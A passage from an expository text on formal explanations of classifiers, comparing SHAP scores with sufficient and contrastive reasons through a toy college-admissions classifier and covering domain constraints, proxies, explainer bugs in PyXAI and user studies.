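The figures for SHAP look better than they are. Yu and colleagues turned scores into a set by taking every feature whose score favoured the prediction. For Bob, this would give his GPA, gender and hometown, since only his failed exam has a negative score. They also counted an explanation as correct if it was sufficient, even if it contained superfluous features. By that standard, a method that listed every feature would always be correct. The vast majority of the correct explanations from all three methods contained superfluous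 features, and SHAP's lead may partly reflect longer lists.

The rules can also exclude too much. On average, they were more than 99 percent accurate on data not used to extract them. But there were about 2,000 rules per data set, so some of the excluded inputs could well describe real people. Suppose everyone with good grades in a college's files had also passed the exam. The extracted rule would exclude Nancy, and "good GPA" would become a correct explanation of Lisa's admission. The rule would also exclude Bob, Scott and Heather, so the test would no longer include any applicant about whom C3 makes a biased decision.

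### Sufficient explanations that hide a defect

These studies measured whether an explanation forces the prediction. Whether it helps an auditor find a defect is a separate matter, as some possible explanations of C3's decisions show:

| Applicant | Explanation | Grade | Protected features named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | good GPA, passed exam | realistic | none |
| Bob | good GPA, male, rich hometown | pessimistic | both |
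| Bob | male, rich hometown | optimistic | both |
| Bob | good GPA | optimistic | none |

The realistic explanation is rated best but reveals nothing about the bias. "Male, rich hometown" fails the test because C3 also refuses men from rich hometowns if their grades are poor, yet it includes exactly the features that make Bob's admission biased. An auditor would learn more from either of the explanations that include both features than from the realistic one.

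A correctness rate of 70 percent therefore doesn't mean that auditors would find 70 percent of defects. To estimate that share, researchers would have to plant defects and see whether people find them, as in the experiments with hospital tags and watermarks.

The test can still be useful to an auditor. When a solver rejects "good GPA" as an explanation for Bob, it returns Nancy, the only applicant with good grades whom C3 refuses. She differs from Bob only in gender and hometown, so the counterexample exposes the bias that the explanation left out. With a larger classifier, the counterexample might also differ from the original applicant in many unprotected features. The auditor could prevent this by fixing those features in the query, but the query would then be the direct test for bias, which doesn't require an explanation of the decision.

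### The dispute over SHAP scores

SHAP assigns scores to features but does not identify any set of features as sufficient. Its critics have therefore compared the scores with relevance, where a feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, argue that relevant features should have some importance and irrelevant ones none. They construct classifiers for which the exact SHAP score is zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one.

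The smallest has two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, and three classes, numbered 0, 3 and 4:

| x₁ | x₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the instance where both features are 1, the class is 3. The value of x₁ alone forces this class, and changing x₁ always changes it. The only sufficient reason is {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected output is 2.5 with nothing known, 3 with x₁ known, 3.5 with x₂ known, and 3 with both known. Each feature's score is its average effect over the two possible orders:

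- Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 2.5 to 3. Learning it second lowers the output from 3.5 to 3. The score is (0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.
- Learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 2.5 to 3.5. Learning it second changes nothing. The score is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

The feature that determines the prediction scores zero, and the one that cannot affect it gets all the credit.

These scores depend on how the classes are numbered. If class 4 were called class 1, the scores would be 1.125 for x₁ and 0.125 for x₂, although the classifier would sort inputs the same way. One could object that averaging class numbers makes no sense because they are only labels, but the problem also arises when the outputs are real quantities. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with the same structure that predicts a number. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1, and otherwise −0.5 or 1.5 depending on x₂.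 With both features at 1, x₁ again scores zero, while x₂ scores 0.25.

The problem also arises in yes-or-no classifiers. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) computed exact scores for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. The second column below gives the share of functions that have the problem for at least one of their 16 instances. The third gives the number of cases found divided by the total number of instances.

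| Problem | Functions affected | Cases per 100 instances |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6 |
| An irrelevant feature scores further from zero than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0 |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant one scores zero | 3.96% | 0.5 |
| An irrelevant feature scores further from zero than all others | 1.90% | 0.2 |

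The last two problems affect a much smaller share of instances than of functions. The count also weights all functions equally, and trained classifiers may not resemble a random function. Still, C3 has the most common problem, since Lisa's gender is irrelevant to her admission but has a score of −5/192.

For the last problem, Marques-Silva and Huang use a function that outputs 1 when the first feature is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. When all four are absent, the output is 0. The absence of the last three is enough to force this output, so the first feature is irrelevant. But it scores about 0.17, while the others score about −0.12 each.

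### Relevance and average contribution

One reply is that relevance and SHAP scores measure different things. Relevance concerns what forces this prediction, whereas a SHAP score is an average change in the expected output. In the four-feature example, the output can be 1 only when the first feature is absent, so learning that it is absent doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. The feature's positive SHAP score correctly describes this effect.

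Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply, but maintain that irrelevant features are "absolutely unimportant" for a prediction. The same example suggests that this claim is too strong. While the first feature is absent, adding any one of the others changes the output to 1. If the first feature were present, no change to the others would affect the output. The first feature does not help to force the output of 0, but it affects how easily the output could change.

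They also argue that irrelevant features never occur in minimal adversarial examples, in which none of the changed features could be left out. They put no limit on the distance between the original and changed inputs, so the changed features form a contrastive explanation. A feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in a contrastive explanation, so the claim is true but largely restates the definition of relevance.

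A non-zero score on an irrelevant feature can be useful to an auditor. The woman with good grades who passed the exam and doesn't come from a rich hometown has only one sufficient reason, {G, E}, so her logical explanations contain no protected feature. But her SHAP scores for gender and hometown are not zero, which shows that C3 uses both features for some applicants. Although it would be misleading to read these scores as reasons for her admission, an auditor checking for bias will learn more from them than from the logical explanations.

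A score of zero for a relevant feature is more worrying, because it can hide a classifier's forbidden dependence on that feature. In the two-feature example, if x₁ were a protected attribute, it would score zero even though it alone determines the prediction. An auditor who relied on that score would miss the dependence, even though SHAP can be defended as measuring an average.

All these examples use exact scores, but in practice people use the SHAP tool, which approximates them. Marques-Silva and Huang report that their earlier experiments found little or no correlation between SHAP's results and the exact scores. The counts above are therefore not estimates of how often SHAP itself misleads people.

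### Scores based on sufficiency

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". By 2026, they and Létoffé had narrowed the criticism to the value function v(S), the quantity that the Shapley formula divides up. SHAP defines v(S) as the expected output. Their corrected SHAP scores keep the formula but replace this value function with one based on the logical definition of an explanation.

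One modest change would be to ignore the numbers assigned to the classes and average only whether the prediction stays the same. In the two-feature example, x₁ would then score 1/2 and x₂ would score zero, as the critics want. But a yes-or-no classifier already outputs 1 or 0, so this change could at most reverse the signs of its scores. In the four-feature example, the first feature would therefore still score further from zero than the others.

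Using sufficiency as the value solves this problem. v(S) is 1 if the features in S force the prediction and 0 if they don't. An irrelevant feature always scores zero, because adding it to an insufficient set never makes the set sufficient. A relevant feature always has a positive score, because it completes at least one sufficient reason, and adding it never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so nothing can cancel its contribution.

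For four of C3's applicants, these scores are:

| Applicant | G | E | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Lisa | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Scott | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Nancy | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose one reveals Bob's features in a random order. His GPA completes a sufficient set whenever his gender or hometown comes before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders. His gender completes a sufficient set only when it comes after his GPA but before his hometown, which happens in one sixth of the orders.

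These corrected scores take a lot of computation, because a solver may have to check a great many sets of features. Létoffé and colleagues therefore include new algorithms for computing the scores in their programme.

The new scores also discard some of the evidence that helped the auditor. For the woman whose only sufficient reason is {G, E}, gender and hometown now score zero, so the scores no longer indicate that C3 uses them. The new scores don't restore the information SHAP lost by averaging, either. Bob's and Lisa's hometowns had the same SHAP score, and both now score 1/6, although only Bob's admission is biased. The bias depends on which features occur together in the sufficient reasons, and scoring each feature separately doesn't show this.

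## What the logical guarantee leaves out

A logical explanation comes with a proof, so researchers can use it to evaluate approximate ones. But the proof concerns a formula, an input space and a stated requirement, and each can differ from what an auditor cares about. For example, the input space may include combinations of feature values that no real person could have.

### Applicants who cannot exist

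Suppose that a rich hometown is the only protected feature of C3, so the college may take gender into account. Suppose also that everyone from a rich hometown has passed the exam, perhaps because the schools there prepare all their pupils for it. Such a known fact is called a domain constraint, and this one can be written R → E ("if R, then E"). It excludes 4 of the 16 applicants, including Bob and Heather.

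Hometown never makes a difference among the remaining 12 possible applicants. If two of them differ only in hometown, the one from the rich hometown must have passed the exam, so the other has too. C3 then admits both if their grades are good and refuses both otherwise.

The test for classifier bias nevertheless finds that C3 is biased. Lisa's sufficient reasons are still {G, E} and {G, R}, and {G, R} contains a protected feature, which proves bias by the theorem of Darwiche and Hirth. That proof depends on two applicants, Nancy and Heather, but Heather cannot exist because she failed the exam despite coming from a rich hometown.

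How false this alarm is depends on the constraint. If the constraint excludes only impossible inputs, such as pregnant men, an auditor loses nothing by ignoring them. The exam constraint, however, only describes past applicants. Heather could be the first pupil from a rich hometown to fail the exam, and C3 would admit her while refusing Nancy.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat the classifier as a function that has no output for impossible inputs. A set of feature values is then sufficient if no possible input has those values and gets another decision. To find such sets, one explains the formula "constraint implies classifier", which for admissions by C3 is

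(R → E) → G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R)

This formula is true of every impossible applicant, so none of them can be a counterexample. The rewriting takes time proportional to the length of the formula, and existing programs can then explain the result. Joining the constraint and the classifier with "and" instead treats impossible applicants as refusals and makes the reasons longer.

The change helps in Nancy's case. Before, her only sufficient reason was that she failed the exam, is not male and does not come from a rich hometown. Under the constraint, failing the exam implies not coming from a rich hometown, so {E, M} is sufficient. This reason does not include the protected feature, so the test for biased decisions correctly classifies her refusal as unbiased. The test remains valid under the new definition, provided that "biased" refers only to possible applicants.

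It does not help with Lisa, because {G, R} still guarantees admission and neither G nor R does so alone. The false alarm about the classifier therefore remains. Gorji and Rubin leave detecting bias under constraints to later work.

Cooper and Amgoud's *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2023) proposes a stricter definition based on coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. It discards an explanation if another covers all the same inputs and more. {G, R} covers two possible applicants, both of whom passed the exam. {G, E} covers these two and two others, so only {G, E} remains and the alarm disappears.

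| Definition | Lisa (admitted) | Nancy (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | {G, E}, {G, R} | {E, M, R} |
| Gorji and Rubin | {G, E}, {G, R} | {E, M} |
| Cooper and Amgoud | {G, E} | {E, M} |

Coverage can also greatly shorten the list of explanations. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier with 21 features outputs the value of the last one, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are 1. An input of all 1s then has 184,756 sufficient reasons with ten features each, all of them side effects of the constraint. Coverage removes these and keeps the one remaining reason, which contains only the last feature.

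Requiring that no other explanation have wider coverage makes explanations harder to compute. Checking that a set is sufficient takes one solver call, but checking the coverage requirement belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because every rival set must be ruled out. Finding one explanation can take as many of these checks as there are features. Cooper and Amgoud also define versions that are based only on recorded inputs and can be computed in polynomial time, but the resulting explanations can conflict with one another. If the records contain no platypus, "it milks its young" can explain why a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" can explain why an eagle is not a mammal, although a platypus does both.

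Coverage may not eliminate false alarms either. If the applicants from rich hometowns were exactly those who passed the exam, {G, E} and {G, R} would cover the same people. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition would keep only one of the two explanations, but it doesn't determine which. An auditor who only wants to know whether C3 is biased can avoid the problem by using the solver to look for two applicants who both satisfy the constraint, differ only in protected features, and get different decisions.

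### Unstated requirements and proxies

For each of these queries, a person must first name the protected features or write down the rule. If nobody thinks of hometown as a protected feature, no test for bias will flag it. A classifier can also discriminate by gender without using gender itself, by using a proxy feature.

Suppose the college replaces C3 with

G ∧ (E ∨ B)

where B means that the applicant attended a particular boys' school, and gender is the protected feature. Gender does not occur in the formula, so changing it cannot alter a decision, and a solver will prove that the classifier is unbiased. But among applicants who failed the exam, only men can get in.

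A constraint can reveal this. Since only boys attended the school, the constraint is B → M. Consider a woman with good grades who failed the exam. Without the constraint, the only sufficient reason for her refusal is that she failed the exam and didn't attend the school. Under Gorji and Rubin's definition, "failed the exam and is female" also becomes a sufficient reason. Cooper and Amgoud's definition removes it, because the original reason also covers the men who went to other schools. The reason about gender is superfluous as a description of the formula. It is technically a false alarm like Lisa's, since no two possible applicants who differ only in gender get different decisions, but it is the explanation that would alert an auditor to the proxy.

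Real proxies are usually less exact. Darwiche and Hirth list zip code, gender and ethnicity as examples of protected features. If an auditor declares zip code protected, the tests will find any dependence on it. But a zip code only makes some ethnicities more likely than others, and a rule without exceptions cannot express that. An auditor who hasn't thought to protect zip code would have to compare approval rates between ethnic groups, which requires data about applicants as well as the formula.

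### Features without a meaning

"Good GPA and male" is easy to understand because each feature, unlike a single pixel, means something by itself. A sufficient set for a handwritten digit can contain hundreds of pixels. These may form a recognisable shape, but the definition of a sufficient set does not favour pixels that are adjacent or belong to the same object.

This matters most for shortcuts like the snow behind the wolves. Snow is a property shared by a vast number of pixel combinations, not a single input feature, so an auditor cannot protect it without a formula for what counts as snow. A hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray is easier, because the auditor can protect all the pixels in that corner and check whether changing them could reverse the prediction. But the solver's search covers every pattern that fits in the corner, including static that would never appear on a real tag.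 If it finds a pattern that reverses the prediction, the network may rely on the tag or may merely be sensitive to unrealistic patterns. To tell these apart, the auditor would need a constraint that allows only realistic tags.

### Too many explanations, and too long

Even with meaningful features, an explanation can be too long to be useful. Izza and colleagues count size among the drawbacks of sufficient reasons because human decision-makers can take in only a limited amount of information. Their work on probabilistic explanations is meant to address this problem.

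Domain constraints can shorten explanations, and Gorji and Rubin prove that they never lengthen the shortest one, but they can increase the number of explanations. In one case study, Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict how patients recover from head injuries. Without constraints, one patient's prediction had a single sufficient reason. It had eight after they added the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one category of age, pupil reaction and so on. Merging the reasons that apply to the same patients left two, which differ only in how they describe the patient's age. One requires the patient to be in the first of seven age groups, and the other requires the patient not to be in the last two. The first is shorter, but the second applies to more patients. Gorji and Rubin see no general reason to prefer either, so they return both.

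Gorji and Rubin's other case study used a decision tree that recognises wins for X in tic-tac-toe. For a board with three X's in the top row, they found 8 sufficient reasons without constraints and 11 after ruling out boards with an X and an O in the same square. When they also required that the players take turns and that X start, the number rose to 46. One of the 46 consists of three empty squares and an O, and includes none of the winning X's. They defend it as correct for boards that result from valid play, but a reader has to work through the rules to see why.

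Showing only the shortest explanations makes the list more manageable. For random forests, *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* reports that 17 of 19 data sets had fewer than ten shortest ways to reverse a decision. But the shortest explanations are not necessarily the most revealing, since Bob's shortest contrastive explanation includes neither his gender nor his hometown.

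Anyone who wants to hide a defect can also exploit this choice. Suppose gender and hometown are both protected again, and the college has to give each admitted applicant one sufficient reason. If its deletion loop always tries to drop the protected features first, it will return an explanation without them whenever one exists. Lisa will then always receive {G, E} instead of {G, R}. This doesn't work for Bob, because both of his sufficient reasons contain a protected feature. But if the rules also allow contrastive explanations, the college can truthfully tell him that he would have been rejected with worse grades. An auditor therefore has to specify which explanation the college must provide, or ask for the complete reason.

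### Access to the model and errors in translation

Proving a statement about a classifier generally requires access to its internal workings. Cooper and Amgoud point out that if a classifier is a black box, or a deep network too large to write down as a function, checking a sufficient set would take an exhaustive search of the inputs. Classifiers known to be monotonic are one exception. But a rejected applicant or an outside auditor usually has only the decisions, and must trust the owner to explain the model that is in use.

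An explainer with access to the model can still give wrong explanations if it translates the model incorrectly. PyXAI is a public program for explaining decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Its developers, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, argue in *PyXAI* that its explanations are faithful because it works from the model itself. But PyXAI's *Release Notes* describe incorrect predictions and explanations for models from newer versions of XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees. XGBoost adds an initial number, the base score, to the outputs of the trees. The newer versions store this number differently, and PyXAI did not handle the change correctly until version 2.0.0.

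C3 shows what such an error can do. Suppose its points version has a base score of 1, so that it admits applicants who satisfy

1 + 3G + E + M + R > 4.5

If an explainer overlooked the base score in the same classifier, it would analyse 3G + E + M + R > 4.5, which requires good grades and at least two of the other three conditions. It would correctly predict Bob's admission but give {G, M, R} as his only sufficient reason. The solver's proof would be valid, but for the wrong classifier. Comparing the formula's predictions with the classifier's could reveal the error, but only if the comparison included someone like Scott, whom the classifier admits and the formula rejects.

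### The dispute over PyXAI

In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, published in November 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues checked PyXAI's output and reported numerous erroneous explanations. PyXAI's developers responded in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* and conceded one bug. In a random forest with two classes, equal numbers of trees can vote for each class, and PyXAI had not properly implemented the rule for such ties, so some of its explanations were wrong. The developers fixed the bug and consider such cases infrequent in practice.

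They attribute most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. Huang and colleagues look for a minimal set of features with the instance's exact values, as in the definition of a sufficient reason used for C3. PyXAI looks for a minimal set of conditions that occur in the trees, such as "A > 5". The developers illustrate the difference with a random forest that decides whether a patient may receive a medication. A is the patient's age, B means that the patient has had a certain vaccine, and the forest says yes when

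((A > 5) ∧ ¬(A > 30)) ∨ ((A > 5) ∧ ¬B)

For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the two definitions give these explanations:

| Type of explanation | Minimal sets of features | Minimal sets of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | A = 25 | over 5 and at most 30; over 5 and unvaccinated |
| Contrastive | change A | become 5 or younger; become older than 30 and vaccinated |

"Over 5 and unvaccinated" is not minimal under the feature-based definition, because it uses both features when age alone is enough. But it also applies to an unvaccinated patient of 60, whom "A = 25" does not cover. The developers argue that this generality helps with debugging. A doctor might accept that a patient can have the medication because he is 25. If the doctor knows that children should not have it, the condition "over 5" shows that the forest breaks a medical rule. The contrastive explanations differ similarly.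 Changing the patient's age can reverse the decision, but changing it to 26 does not.

The reply also covers impossible inputs. A program that treats "A > 5" and "A > 30" as independent conditions can allow a patient who is over 30 but not over 5. PyXAI can load a domain theory, a set of constraints that rules out such combinations. According to the developers, two of the erroneous contrastive explanations that Huang and colleagues present disappear with a domain theory loaded.

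The reply is convincing about minimality. A set of conditions can be minimal even if the set of features it mentions is not, and Marques-Silva, one of the critics, acknowledges that one can generalise explanations from exact values to other relations. But the difference in definitions does not justify an explanation that fails to guarantee the prediction, as happened with the tied votes. It also does not help a user who leaves out the domain theory without knowing that the result depends on it.

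Marques-Silva considers validation essential, because the formal guarantees matter only if one can check the explainers for bugs. He notes some work on certified explainers, which come with a proof that the program is correct. Such a proof would still have to cover the translation from the trained model to the formula. A contrastive explanation is simpler to check, since anyone with the original model can run it on the changed input, but a claim of sufficiency usually has no such quick check.

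### What users make of formal explanations

A correct explanation may still not help the person who reads it. FoX (2024), a formal explainer for models that predict software defects, provides some evidence on this. Defects here are bugs in the code that the classifier examines, not faults in the classifier. In a survey of 54 practitioners, 86 percent found FoX useful and 74 percent found it trustworthy.

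These figures suggest that formal explanations can appeal to people outside the field that invented them. They do not show that practitioners using FoX fixed more bugs or could tell a good prediction from a bad one. Opinions about a formal explainer also do not show what the proof adds, because readers might have liked an equally clear explanation that had no proof.

Trust is an especially difficult measure to use when the classifier may have a defect, because high trust is good only if the model deserves it. In the husky experiment, the desired result was a fall in trust. A proof might even increase unwarranted trust if readers think it covers more than it does. For example, someone who learns that "good GPA and passed exam" provably guarantees Lisa's admission might conclude that C3 is fair.

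A controlled experiment could test this. Researchers would plant a defect in a classifier and give one group sufficient reasons, another group explanations from LIME or Anchors, and a third group only the predictions. They would count how many people in each group found the defect, and how many reported one in a classifier that had none. The experiments with huskies and dog breeds did not test sufficient reasons. The new experiment should include decisions like Lisa's as well as ones like Bob's, because a correct explanation can mislead a reader only when it leaves the defect out.
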